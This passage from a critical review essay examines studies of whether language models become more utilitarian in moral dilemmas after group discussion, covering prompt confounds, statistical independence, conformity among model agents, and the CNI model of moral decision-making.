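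Three of the twelve results are clear increases and three are clear decreases. The decrease for GPT-4.1 on omissions, −1.92, is larger than any increase in either table. It would reduce the 30% in the running example to about 6%. The claim that all models become more utilitarian in groups therefore holds only for personal dilemmas, and the final abstract limits it to those. Some sentences in the July text are broader, including one in the conclusion that models "uniformly exhibit a pronounced utilitarian boost".

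No single tendency explains all the results in the table. If discussion made models more inclined to act, ratings should rise for actions and fall for omissions. Gemma's ratings moved that way, though only the fall was significant. Qwen2.5's ratings fell for actions and rose for omissions, while Qwen3's rose for actions but did not fall for omissions.

In the table, Qwen3 and QwQ have the same estimate, standard error and test statistic for actions, which looks like a copying mistake. The accompanying text also refers to a "Qwen3.5", which is not one of the six models. Even if one of the identical rows is wrong, the reversals for Gemma 3, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 remain.

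### Do the scores match the arguments?

A model could argue against poisoning the patient but still give a score of 6, so its score would mean little. To check whether the scores matched the arguments, Keshmirian and colleagues recruited 112 people in the United States to rate about 1% of the arguments. Two people rated each of these from 1 to 7 on how far it supported a utilitarian approach and, separately, a deontological one. The models' scores correlated with the average utilitarian rating at r = 0.58.

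That correlation is reasonable, but its square is 0.34, so the scores account for only about a third of the variation in how utilitarian the arguments seemed to readers. Some of the remaining variation must come from the readers, since only two untrained people read each argument.

The correlations for separate kinds of dilemma are based on few arguments. The correlation was 0.53 for personal dilemmas, based on 42 arguments, and 0.70 for impersonal dilemmas, based on 29. For statements about instrumental harm it was −0.39, based on only six. The 95% confidence interval for that last correlation runs from roughly −0.91 to 0.61, so we can't tell whether the true correlation is negative, which would be alarming, or positive.

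The raters scored how utilitarian each argument was, not whether they agreed with it, so a rater who found the poisoning monstrous could still give the highest score to an argument for it. The July text describes the overall correlation as evidence of alignment between the models' outputs and "human moral intuitions", but these scores don't measure the raters' own moral views.

The check doesn't confirm the shift itself either. The 42 arguments about personal dilemmas are spread over six models and three conditions, which leaves two or three for each combination. A direct test would have shown people unlabeled solo and group arguments about the same dilemma and asked which ones favored the harmful act more. The researchers report that an ethics expert and a language model also found the arguments coherent and consistent with their scores, which makes it less likely that the higher ratings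 are random noise from long conversations.

### Public or private ratings?

Compliance could explain a rise in the public ratings more easily than a rise in the private ones, so it matters which ratings produced the headline result. Keshmirian and colleagues don't state explicitly in either version which ones they used in the regression. In the July text, they call the rating at the end of each message the agent's "utilitarian score", which suggests the public ratings. In the results section, they compare solo ratings with ratings "after consensus", which could mean the last public ratings or the private ones. In the poster, they describe the private score just before a regression on "the agents' scores", which suggests the private ratings.

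The number of ratings is another sign that the data set probably leaves out most of the public ones. A model that judges a dilemma in all three conditions produces 36 ratings: one alone, 12 public and 2 private in a pair, and 18 public and 3 private in a triad. With six models and three repetitions, 51,090 ratings would cover only about 79 dilemmas and questionnaire items if none were left out. The study seems to have used more than that. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has nine statements, a set of real-life cases has 32, and the appendix on solo ratings refers to 32 dilemmas in its analysis of the personal ones. That would leave six items for the impersonal dilemmas, the omissions and everything else.

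The headline figures most likely come from the private ratings, though the final-round scores would fit the count equally well. The researchers have released their code, so running it could show which were used.

### The two conditions differ in more than company

Only the group prompt asks for consensus and invites a change of opinion, and small differences like these can matter. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg found that the way earlier studies presented the options had biased their results, and that models' answers depend heavily on the form of the prompt. Keshmirian and colleagues give a single wording for each condition, so their main comparison can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the wording.

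If the headline figures come from the private ratings, the mismatch is smaller than it first seems. The private-rating prompt uses nearly the same words as the solo prompt to request a "private, detailed argument" and a score. But it also includes the whole discussion and a reminder that the goal was consensus, and it uses the phrase "current opinion" where the solo prompt has only "opinion".

A request for consensus explains why copies would end up agreeing, but not why they would agree on a higher number. The invitation to adjust doesn't favor either direction. But when most copies start near the bottom of the scale, they have more room to move up than down, so the invitation could still produce more upward moves.

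Comparing the first score given in each discussion with the solo scores would show how much the wording contributes, because the first copy to speak answers the group prompt before any other copy has spoken. If its first score is already higher than the solo scores, the prompt is responsible for that part of the shift, and only the remainder can come from the exchange. The experiment must have produced these first scores, but neither version reports the comparison.

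A solo model also writes only one answer, with no chance to reconsider, while each copy in a pair writes six messages and then a private reflection. Keshmirian and colleagues later ran a self-debate control to address this difference.

The impersonal dilemmas provide the best support for the main result. They used the same prompts, request for consensus and number of rounds, but the pooled ratings did not change. Together with the reversals on omissions, this shows that the format doesn't push every rating upward, so an explanation based on format has to account for why it affects direct harm in particular. One possible explanation is drift from a low starting point. I would most like to see that one tested, and a table of solo averages by dilemma would help considerably.

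### Ratings from one conversation are not independent

Three copies that have just spent six rounds agreeing with one another will tend to give similar private ratings. Counting those as three separate pieces of evidence exaggerates how much the experiment has shown, much as it would to count the members of a Munich group as independent. The usual remedy is a term in the regression for each conversation. The published formula from Keshmirian and colleagues has no such term:

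opinion ~ Group + (Rep | item)

In words, the rating depends on the condition, the dilemma, and a trend across repetitions that can differ between dilemmas. The trend is odd to include, because the third run of a dilemma has no connection with the first two. According to the July text, adding it improved the fit considerably. This may be because ratings from the same conversation share a repetition number, so the trend may absorb a little of their similarity.

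To estimate roughly how much the missing term could matter, suppose the three private ratings in a triad correlate at 0.9. A standard formula multiplies the variance of their average by 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.9 = 2.8, which makes the standard error up to 1.67 times as large. This would reduce the ratio of the poster's personal effect to its standard error from 14.3 to about 8.6, so the pooled result would remain well above the conventional significance threshold of about 2. Even if the regression had used all 21 ratings from every triad, the same correction would leave a ratio of about 3.3.

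The evidence of a shift is weaker for GPT-4.1. Its shift is 3.35 times its standard error, and the correction for triads could reduce that to about 2.0, before any allowance for testing six models at once. That makes the evidence borderline, so "all six models" slightly overstates the result, even for personal dilemmas.

The regression also assumes that discussion shifts ratings by the same amount for every dilemma of a given type, though it lets some dilemmas have higher ratings than others. If discussion sharply raises ratings for the infectious patient and lowers them for the footbridge, the published standard errors will understate how much the result might change with a new set of dilemmas. Correcting for this would require the individual ratings, and the correction could matter more than adding the missing term for conversations.

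Repeating the same trials makes the estimate more precise for these six models, dilemmas and prompts, but adds no new model or dilemma. With enough runs, the researchers could make almost any p-value tiny, provided the true effect is not exactly zero.

The poster is another reason not to rely on the reported precision. For pairs judging personal dilemmas, the standard error is 0.0815 in the July text and 0.0349 in the poster. With the same regression, a reduction of that size would take more than five times as much data, and the poster doesn't explain it. The estimates barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.74, so the shift in personal dilemmas looks solid, though its exact margin of error is uncertain.

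## Experiments that change who takes part, and other studies of model groups

In the main experiment, each model talked only to copies of itself. Keshmirian and colleagues then paired different models, paired models of different sizes, and instructed copies to reason from particular moral outlooks. They also ran the self-debate control. Their poster describes these experiments briefly and omits important details, but the results still help narrow down what causes the shift.

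### Copies of one model and pairs of different models

Pairs of copies of the same model rated the harmful acts 0.29 higher in log-odds than models did alone, while pairs of different models rated them 0.30 lower. If 30% of solo ratings reach a given level, about 36% would reach it after two copies talk, and about 24% after two different models talk. Both results are around four times their standard errors. Two ratings from one conversation are not independent, however, and if they correlate at 0.9, as assumed earlier for triads, the results are about three times their standard errors, which is still enough to take both seriously.

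The figure for copies is much smaller than the shift of 0.74 that the same poster reports for pairs judging personal dilemmas. It is close to 0.31, the result for personal and impersonal dilemmas together, so the follow-up may have pooled the two kinds. If it did, the −0.30 doesn't show how mixed pairs judge personal dilemmas alone.

The baseline is a more serious problem. Alone, GPT-4.1 gave personal dilemmas an average rating of 2.66 and QwQ gave them 3.56, for a joint average of 3.11. If the two discussed some dilemmas and ended at 3.0, their rating would be below their joint average but above GPT-4.1's solo average. A comparison between mixed pairs and solo models is fair only if the solo ratings come from the same models in the same proportions. Keshmirian and colleagues don't say on the poster which models they paired or how they weighted the solo ratings.

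If ratings really do fall in mixed pairs, two explanations of the shift are harder to defend. One is that the format alone pushes ratings up. Mixed pairs presumably had the same prompts, the same request for consensus and the same number of rounds as pairs of copies, so their ratings should have risen too. The other is that groups reason better because their members raise new considerations. A different model should raise more of these than a copy would, so mixed pairs should have shifted up the most. Someone could reply that the extra considerations favored the rule against killing, but then better reasoning no longer explains why copies move the other way.

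Copies of the same model may agree with each other easily. When one copy writes that the doctor had no good options, the other was already fairly likely to write that sentence, and may build on it where a different model would object. This would explain why copies' verdicts shift together, but not why they become more utilitarian.

### Pairs of different sizes

Keshmirian and colleagues list a figure of 1.40 for pairs of models of different sizes, but it is unclear whether this is a rise or a fall. (A model's size is the number of adjustable values in its network, and larger models are usually more capable.) The table suggests a large rise, because its caption describes the figures as group-versus-solo contrasts and the fall in mixed pairs has a minus sign. But according to a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes, pairs of different sizes reversed the effect and became more deontological.

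The summary is unreliable, because it also gives 0.31 as the shift for personal dilemmas, when that is the figure for both kinds of dilemma together. The poster lists a standard error of 0.17 and a z-value of 9.28 for this result, but 1.40 divided by 0.17 is about 8.2, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

In the running example, a rise of 1.40 would take 30% to about 63%, while a fall of 1.40 would take it to about 10%. The summary recommends mixing models of different sizes to remove the utilitarian shift. If the poster's sign is right, following that advice would instead produce one of the largest shifts in the study.

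The baseline matters even more here than for pairs of different models, because small models may give quite different ratings from large ones before any discussion. If the solo ratings came only from the large models, part of the 1.40 could reflect the small models' usual ratings rather than the conversation.

### Assigned moral outlooks

In another test, Keshmirian and colleagues told agents to reason in a deontological, utilitarian or neutral way. Ratings rose by 0.377 during the discussion (p = 0.010) in pairs where both agents had deontological instructions, and fell by 0.323 (p < 0.0001) in pairs where one had deontological and the other utilitarian instructions. It is unclear from the poster whether these figures are log-odds or points on the scale.

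Unlike the main result, these figures compare two stages of the same discussion. Keshmirian and colleagues subtracted the first-round ratings from the joint ratings, and the models had already received a group prompt before the first round. The rise in ratings for pairs of deontologists therefore can't come from the difference in wording between the solo and group prompts, which might explain the main result. Something in the exchange or the extra rounds of writing must have produced it.

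The rise also counts against group polarization as an explanation. Two agents instructed to respect moral rules are very like-minded, so if polarization were the cause, they should have encouraged each other to reject the harm more firmly.

However, the instructions may have lost influence as the conversation grew, which can happen with language models. The agents would then have returned to their usual ratings. Suppose a model normally rates some act 3, but rates it 2 with deontological instructions and 6 with utilitarian ones. As the instructions lost influence, two deontologists' ratings would rise from 2 toward 3, and a mixed pair's average would fall from 4 toward 3. Both reported results would follow even if discussion itself had no effect on moral judgment.

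The poster gives no result for pairs of utilitarian agents, which would be a useful comparison. If their ratings fell, fading instructions would be a good explanation, whereas a rise from an already high level would look more like a real utilitarian shift. It would also help to test a single agent with deontological instructions that writes as many messages as a pair does. If its ratings rose by the same amount, the rise would not depend on having a partner.

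Keshmirian and colleagues conclude from the mixed pairs that giving agents different moral frameworks is a promising way to undo the shift. This may well work, but a designer who adds a deontologist to a group is choosing which way to move the ratings, and how far they move probably depends on how strongly the instructions are worded.

### What self-debate could rule out

Self-debate tests whether the extra writing in a discussion could raise ratings by itself. If a model's ratings rose as much alone as in a pair, the extra writing could explain the increase without group dynamics.

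The poster describes the control without giving its result. The Paper Notes summary reports no significant shift, but the summary contains errors elsewhere, so this result is best treated as unconfirmed.

A null result from self-debate would count against the idea that a longer exchange is enough, and against the idea that models become more utilitarian whenever they think again. It would not show that a partner's arguments cause the shift, because a model with no partner also can't be asked to reach a consensus and sees only its own scores. In addition, a model in self-debate has to look for faults in its answer, while models in a discussion are told to contribute and to adjust if the arguments warrant it. Looking for faults could keep ratings down for reasons that have little to do with being alone.

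A closer control would keep the transcript from a real discussion and change only its description. One copy of the model would be told that the messages came from a partner, and another that they were its own earlier notes. Any difference between their final ratings would then come from attributing the messages to someone else.

### Do ratings drift toward the middle of the scale?

The follow-up tests are also relevant to the possibility that discussion simply pulls ratings toward 4, whatever the dilemma. This is an inference from the published figures, not a finding of any of these studies.

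Several results fit a shift toward the middle of the scale, at 4. Copies of one model start below 4 on personal dilemmas, and their ratings rise. Two deontologists presumably start even lower, and their ratings also rise. The average rating of a pair with one deontologist and one utilitarian would fall if the utilitarian started further from the middle, for example at 7 when the deontologist started at 2.

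The fall in ratings among pairs of different models does not fit the idea that groups drift toward the middle of the scale. All six models averaged below 4 on personal dilemmas when alone, so such drift should have raised any pair's ratings. The explanation can be right only if the follow-up used different models or included dilemmas that the models initially rated above 4.

Keshmirian and colleagues printed one complete discussion in the July text, and it is also hard to reconcile with drift toward the middle. In the dilemma, a parent in wartime must choose which of two children an enemy doctor will kill in his experiments. If the parent refuses, the doctor will kill both. Two copies of a model discuss the parent's choice of one child. Their scores over twelve messages are 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and their private ratings are 7 and 6. If the copies were drifting toward the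 middle, their scores should have stopped rising around 4.

No score in that conversation is lower than the one before it. Each copy seems to accept the current score and sometimes add a point. A single example can't show how common this pattern is, and the researchers may have picked it because the shift was so clear. The sacrifice in this dilemma is also unusually easy to approve of, because the chosen child would die even if the parent refused, whereas the stranger in the footbridge case is safe unless somebody pushes him.

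In the reversals, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became less accepting of harmful omissions after discussion. These drops in acceptance support the account if the models' average solo ratings were above 4, and count against it if they were below 4. The published figures don't include those averages.

Drift toward the middle therefore probably explains at most some of the shift. Researchers could easily test this with sacrificial dilemmas that a model rates 5 or 6 on its own. Drift would lower those ratings, while a real utilitarian shift would raise them or leave them high.

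### MAEBE: groups of six answering a questionnaire

Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) found movement in the opposite direction, toward the ends of the scale. In their workshop paper *MAEBE* (Multi-Agent Emergent Behavior Evaluation), they gave groups of six agents a 90-statement questionnaire about utilitarian principles. Marraffini and colleagues had developed it for *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which compared fifteen models with people. The questionnaire expands the nine-statement Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and, like the original, covers impartial beneficence and instrumental harm on a seven-point scale.

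Erisken and colleagues used six models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3, and small versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They arranged them in several ways:

- In a ring of copies, six agents running the same model took turns in a shared chat.
- In a mixed ring, each of the six models supplied one agent, and the order of speakers varied at random.
- In a star, the agents could not see a shared chat. A supervisor, played by a GPT or Qwen model, spoke to them one at a time and tried to bring them to agreement.
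- In another version of the star, the supervisor tried to talk the agents out of their initial answers.

The rings ran for four rounds, and the researchers averaged the last round's answers to get the group's answer. They put each question to every model and group 12 times and collected more than 237,000 responses. When they tested a model alone, they still told it that it belonged to a group. This removes one weakness of the main six-model experiment, where the solo and group prompts described different situations.

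Single models tended to score low on instrumental harm and high on impartial beneficence. In rings of copies of the same model, the scores shifted visibly, and for most models the researchers could not show statistically that solo scores predicted group scores. One pattern they describe is amplification, in which agents seem to build on each other's answers and take a more pronounced position than any would alone. The mixed ring also showed signs of amplification when compared with the average of the six solo models.

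Group polarization predicts this kind of amplification, which also suggests a different result for harm from the one in the main experiment. If single models mostly reject instrumental harm and groups amplify that rejection, groups should become less willing to harm people for a greater good, and so less utilitarian in that respect. They should still become more utilitarian in their impartiality, because single models already lean that way.

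Several differences between the studies might explain the conflict. The questionnaire asks about general statements, and a group may hold firm more easily on a principle than on a case with a dying patient and sympathetic details. Groups of six may also behave differently from pairs and triads. Message length is a less likely cause. Erisken and colleagues asked for only a short rationale, while the other team asked for detailed arguments, but when Erisken and colleagues varied the length of responses, the scores changed only slightly.

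Unlike the groups in the six-model study, the MAEBE groups gave no private ratings, so amplification might partly be compliance.

### How much the wording matters

Erisken and colleagues also tested whether rewording the statements would change the models' answers. They reversed both the meaning of each statement and the scale. For example, a statement that torturing an innocent person can be permissible would become a statement that it is impermissible, and 7 would now mean strong disagreement. Someone with a settled view should give the same score on both versions.

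Most models' scores for instrumental harm changed greatly when the wording changed, and some crossed the neutral point, so that a model seemed to oppose harm in one version and accept it in the other. Their scores for impartial beneficence changed less, and in no consistent direction. Llama was the exception, since its harm score stayed nearly constant while its beneficence score changed greatly. Groups were about as sensitive to the rewording as single models, so discussion did not make the answers more stable.

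The models' written reasons suggest that they understood the reversed questions. Erisken and colleagues propose that training to be harmless makes a model react most strongly to the first mention of harm in a question, and reversing a statement changes what comes first. They present this as a hypothesis, and it would need a separate test.

Whatever the cause, this finding is a problem for the six-model study, because its researchers used one wording of the question throughout. If rewording can move a model across the midpoint, the shift of about a quarter of a point might be larger, smaller or absent with a different question. Researchers could check this by asking how *unacceptable* the doctor's decision was and reversing the scale to match.

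### Was there peer pressure?

By the fourth round, most of the MAEBE groups had converged on a single answer. Erisken and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasons agents gave, and concluded that pressure to agree with the others was a common reason for changing an answer. They found this even in the star arrangement, where agents knew about the rest of the group only through the supervisor.

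The supervisor had limited control over how the other models reasoned. When a GPT model supervised, the others' reasoning did not consistently become like that of GPT-only groups, nor did it settle at an average of the agents' usual patterns.

It's less clear that the convergence arose on its own, because Erisken and colleagues chose their general instructions partly for producing a single shared answer on most questions within four rounds. A different prompt might have left more disagreement, so the amount of convergence is weak evidence of how strongly models conform by default. The agents' stated reasons are also imperfect evidence of causes, since an agent that writes that it is moving toward the group's view may be describing what happened without identifying the cause.

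### Two agents that must agree

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), which studies agents with different personas arguing about moral cases, notes that most research on debate between models is about factual accuracy. Among the exceptions, an experiment in Wu and Deng's *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?* (2025) is similar to the main study but found almost no shift. Wu and Deng tested Qwen-1.5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 on 12 scenarios adapted from real events. Each scenario had four versions because a moral norm could either prohibit or call for an action, and the action's benefits could be greater or smaller than its harms.

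Two agents judged each case under one of two conditions. In the parallel condition, they decided separately and then learned each other's decision. In the collaborative condition, they repeated this until they agreed.

In the versions most like a sacrificial dilemma, a norm prohibits an act that would do more good than harm. Qwen-1.5 accepted none of these acts in either condition, and DeepSeek-R1 accepted 67% in both. Llama 3's acceptance rate rose from 8% to 17%, but that is only one more scenario out of 12.

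The only clear change in DeepSeek-R1's decisions was that it accepted fewer actions that a norm called for. Its acceptance fell from 96% to 92% when benefits exceeded costs, and from 96% to 83% when they did not.

Only Qwen-1.5's sensitivity to norms changed significantly, falling from 0.33 to 0.21 on the index that Wu and Deng took from the CNI model. Its preference for inaction also fell slightly, from 1.00 to 0.95. Working together, its two agents accepted fewer actions that a norm called for (25% instead of 33%) and accepted one prohibited act whose harms exceeded its benefits, up from none. This pattern fits norm relaxation, since norms lost influence and outcomes gained none. But each of these differences again amounts to a single scenario.

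The mostly null result is weaker evidence against a utilitarian shift than it may seem. Wu and Deng turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so the ten repetitions of each case mostly produced the same answer and added little information. Two agents running the same model without randomness would also tend to agree at once, leaving them nothing to discuss, whereas the main study made its agents talk for six rounds even when they agreed. Most of the shift in the main study also came from moves like 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale, which a yes-or-no decision can't register.

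### Everyday dilemmas and who gives way

Some experiments show less about utilitarian verdicts and more about how models influence one another's judgments. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose the posts on which the forum's users had disagreed most. The models had up to four rounds to decide who, if anyone, was at fault. Their instructions were to prioritize reaching the correct verdict and not to change their verdicts merely to agree.

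In one format, two models answered at the same time and saw each other's answers only afterwards. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of the dilemmas it debated with Claude and 0.6% (six dilemmas) of those it debated with Gemini. When debating GPT-4.1, Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% of dilemmas and Gemini in 41.2%.

These percentages include the many dilemmas on which the models agreed immediately. GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first on 464 dilemmas and later agreed on 290 of them. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six, so at least 284 must have ended with its original verdict. The two models never agreed on the remaining 174.

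GPT-4.1 was also the most lenient of the three, initially finding the person who posted the story not at fault in about 80% of cases, compared with just over half for Claude and Gemini. When it debated Gemini, their shared verdicts became more lenient than Gemini's own because GPT-4.1 didn't change its verdicts. A group can shift in this way even if discussion doesn't generally make models more lenient.

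The same mechanism might explain why mixed pairs became less utilitarian in the six-model study. GPT-4.1 gave the lowest solo ratings there. If it was in many of the mixed pairs and rarely changed its ratings, its partners would have lowered theirs to match. This is speculative, because the poster doesn't list the pairs, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested different kinds of dilemma.

The order in which models speak also matters. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen had the models take turns, so that later speakers saw earlier verdicts, GPT-4.1 and Gemini became highly conforming, while Claude conformed less. To separate inertia from conformity, the researchers fitted a statistical model in which the probability of a verdict depends on both, as well as on the language model's usual preferences and the dilemma. Inertia is how much more likely a model is to give a verdict if it gave the same one in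 the previous round. Conformity is how much more likely a verdict becomes each time another model gives it.

The results from the two formats are easier to reconcile if GPT-4.1 mainly sticks to what it has already written. It defends a verdict it has already given, but when it speaks second it has none to defend and tends to accept the one it sees. The discussions in the six-model study also went in turns, so the first copy's opening score may have had more influence than any later argument. Keshmirian and colleagues could check this by comparing each discussion's first score with its last.

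When models in the Reddit debates came to agree on a verdict, the values in their explanations also became more alike. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used another language model to list up to five values behind each explanation, such as honest communication or personal autonomy. The overlap between the two models' lists grew by 30–60% in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, but by only 6–17% in those that stayed deadlocked. A model that changes its verdict therefore seems to adopt some of its partner's reasons too, although it could be using them to justify a change it made for other reasons. The lists are also fairly rough, since their overlap with a human judge's choices was 0.53 on a scale where 1 means identical.

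### Mixed groups that write rules and sit on panels

Groups of copies of one model and mixed groups also behaved differently when they had to write laws. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents proposed rules for four cases about the governance of AI, argued for them and voted. The study compared groups of five copies with groups of ten different models. In the mixed groups, agents voted for their own proposal between 3% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. Among copies the rates were often much higher, reaching 87% for Llama 2 and 74% for Qwen3. Agents changed their votes between consecutive rounds 72% of the time in mixed groups and 43% of the time among copies.

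Group size accounts for some of the differences. The rule proposed first won 25% of the time among copies and 12% in mixed groups, which Hota and Jokinen interpret as a greater first-speaker advantage among copies. But an agent picked at random would win about 20% of the time in a five-agent group of copies and 10% in a ten-agent mixed group, so group size explains most of that gap. The rates of self-voting are too high for group size to explain. They also complicate the idea that copies agree easily with one another, because the copies often preferred their own proposals. The scoring may have encouraged this, since agents earned points when their own rule won and were not told to reach a consensus.

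Changing the members of a panel can change individual votes as well as the total. *Simulating Ethics* (2025) presents a system for staging debates between model personas with different ethical views, using the question of who should get a ventilator when there are too few. A post on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog describes two such debates with partly different panels. In one, the consequentialist and the intensive-care nurse voted to let doctors take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another with a better prognosis. The other four voted for a policy that combined clinical need with a lottery.

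When a legal adviser was on the panel and explained the possible legal consequences of withdrawing a ventilator, the nurse voted for the lottery instead. The adviser raised a specific, relevant consideration, which is how discussion is supposed to work. But a single changed vote could also be chance, so showing that the argument made the difference would require repeated debates with and without the adviser.

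## Questionnaires that separate outcomes, rules and a preference for acting

A higher rating after a discussion could come from more weight on outcomes, less weight on the rule against killing, or a greater readiness to act. An ordinary sacrificial dilemma can't distinguish between these explanations because each would raise the same rating.

The remedy is to vary the outcome and the rule independently. Someone who approves of diverting the trolley whether this saves five people or only one gives an answer that looks utilitarian, but the outcome doesn't affect it. Someone who refuses to act just as often when a rule calls for the act as when a rule forbids it may just dislike acting. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) presents the CNI model, which uses such comparisons to estimate sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity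 to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

### Four versions of one dilemma

The model needs answers to four versions of each dilemma. For the doctor's case, they might be:

- **Poisoning, deadly disease.** The doctor could poison a patient who is about to spread a deadly disease. A rule forbids this, and the benefits exceed the costs.
- **Poisoning, mild cold.** The doctor could poison a patient who is about to spread a cold. A rule forbids this, and the costs exceed the benefits.
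- **Rescue, mild cold.** A colleague is about to poison the patient with the cold, and the doctor could step in. A rule calls for saving the patient, and the benefits exceed the costs.
- **Rescue, deadly disease.** A colleague is about to poison the patient with the deadly disease, and the doctor could step in. A rule calls for saving the patient, but the costs exceed the benefits.

Only the poisoning with the deadly disease is a standard sacrificial dilemma. In both versions with the cold, the rule and the outcome favor the same choice.

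### The decision tree and its equations

The CNI model treats each answer as a yes or no to acting, reached in up to three steps:

1. With probability C, the outcome settles the answer, and the person acts only if the benefits exceed the costs.
2. If the outcome doesn't settle it, the rule does so with probability N, and the person acts only if the rule calls for it.
3. If neither settles it, the person holds back with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

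Adding up the paths that end in acting gives four equations, which Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, adapt from the 2017 paper:

P(act | forbidden, net benefit) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

P(act | forbidden, net cost) = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

P(act | required, net benefit) = C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

P(act | required, net cost) = (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

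All three parameters run from 0 to 1. Outcomes have no influence when C is 0, and rules have none when N is 0. A value of 0.5 for I means no preference between acting and not acting.

Subtracting one equation from another shows that C is how much less often people approve of a forbidden act when it does no good on balance than when it does. The drop for a required act should be the same size. When outcomes are equally good, people approve of required acts more often than forbidden ones by (1 − C)N. Since there are four proportions and only three unknowns, one comparison is left to test the model. If the two drops differ by more than chance would explain, the model doesn't fit the data.

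### One rating, three possible causes

An invented example shows why the extra versions matter. Suppose a person starts with C = 0.30, N = 0.60 and I = 0.50, and later approves of the ordinary sacrifice more often. In each of the last three columns, one parameter changes by enough to produce the same increase in approval.

| Probability of acting | At the start | C raised to 0.45 | N cut to 0.26 | I cut to 0.07 |
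|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, deadly disease | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Poisoning, mild cold | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Rescue, mild cold | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Rescue, deadly disease | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The top row alone isn't enough to tell the three changes apart. Poisoning a patient over a cold becomes less acceptable if outcomes count for more, and more acceptable if the rule has weakened or the person has become more willing to act. The rescue cases, where the rule calls for acting, separate those last two.

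The same thing can happen in real data. One of the 2017 studies examined why people with high psychopathy scores give more utilitarian verdicts. Low scorers had C = 0.27, N = 0.36 and I = 0.59, and high scorers had C = 0.13, N = 0.00 and I = 0.53. With these values, the equations predict that low scorers will approve of a beneficial sacrifice 46% of the time and high scorers 54%. For harm that does no good on balance, the predictions are 19% and 41%. A researcher using only ordinary dilemmas would have called the high scorers more utilitarian, although outcomes influenced them about half as much as low scorers.

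### What changed in human groups

Rokosz and colleagues used the same kind of modeling in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* and found that human groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were. Groups and individuals did not differ in their sensitivity to norms or their general aversion to acting.

This is the best evidence that the human shift involves more attention to outcomes. It counts against norm relaxation, which should have lowered N. It also counts against the idea that groups merely judge every choice more leniently. Leniency would have made pointless harm more acceptable too, whereas a rise in C alone makes it slightly less acceptable. The Munich experiments couldn't test this because every scenario confirmed that the sacrifice had worked.

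The result fits less well with the proposal that groups shift because their members feel less stress. Gawronski and colleagues describe experiments in which happiness made people more utilitarian by lowering N. If the Munich groups shifted because their members felt better, one might expect N to fall in groups too, although being relaxed is not quite the same as being happy.

The lack of a difference in I is less certain than the difference in C. Gawronski and colleagues used four studies with enough dilemmas to estimate the parameters for each person, and checked how well estimates from the two halves of the dilemmas agreed. The reliability was 0.65 for C and 0.67 for N but only 0.35 for I, so a real difference in I would be easier to miss. Still, the Munich results for omissions also suggest that a readiness to act isn't the main cause.

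### Objections to the CNI model

The psychologists Baron and Goodwin rejected the model in a 2020 critique, and Gawronski and colleagues replied in the same journal later that year.

One objection is that a preference for inaction can be a way of following the rule "first, do no harm". Gawronski and colleagues agree, and concede that some of their labels are potentially misleading. N measures only whether people treat forbidden and required acts differently. Someone who never acts for fear of hurting somebody gets an N of 0 and an I of 1, yet may be following a moral rule more strictly than anyone else in the sample. A fall in a group's I could therefore also mean that the group relaxed a moral rule.

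Baron and Goodwin also asked participants which rules applied to some of the dilemmas, and many gave answers that conflicted with the design. The model's developers reply that people can conform to a rule without thinking of it, so the relevant evidence is whether their answers differ between forbidden and required acts. The model fit the data in 21 of the developers' 23 published studies, and N was above zero in all of them except one subsample of people with high psychopathy scores.

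This fairly answers the complaint about conscious rules, but the good fit is less impressive than it sounds because the test checks only whether the two drops match within each group of participants. Other assumptions could be wrong without affecting the result.

The critique did turn up a faulty item. Gawronski and colleagues rechecked their six basic dilemmas and found that in one, about an abduction, the rule had no significant effect in six of eight studies and the wrong effect in the other two. They now advise researchers to leave that dilemma out, though removing it changed the statistical significance of only one of the 24 comparisons in the 2017 paper.

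Baron and Goodwin were also suspicious of answers that go against both the rule and the outcome, which they call "perverse". In the dilemma about assisted suicide, between 21% and 34% of answers favored acting even when the rule and the outcome both opposed it. Baron and Goodwin suggest that people who answer this way disagree with the researchers' assumptions or aren't paying attention. Gawronski and colleagues accept that attention checks are necessary. But they say that details of a scenario can make acting more attractive in all four versions without affecting C or N, which depend on differences between versions.

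### Does it matter whether outcomes or rules come first?

The objection most relevant to groups is about the order of the steps. The tree puts outcomes before rules, and Gawronski and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary, because a tree with rules first fits any data set equally well. Baron and Goodwin argued that changing the order could reverse some findings. Gawronski and colleagues replied that Baron and Goodwin had reanalyzed the data with an older model that doesn't separate out the preference for inaction. When Gawronski and colleagues reversed the order in the CNI model itself, every relationship kept its direction, and 21 of 24 comparisons had the same result for statistical significance.

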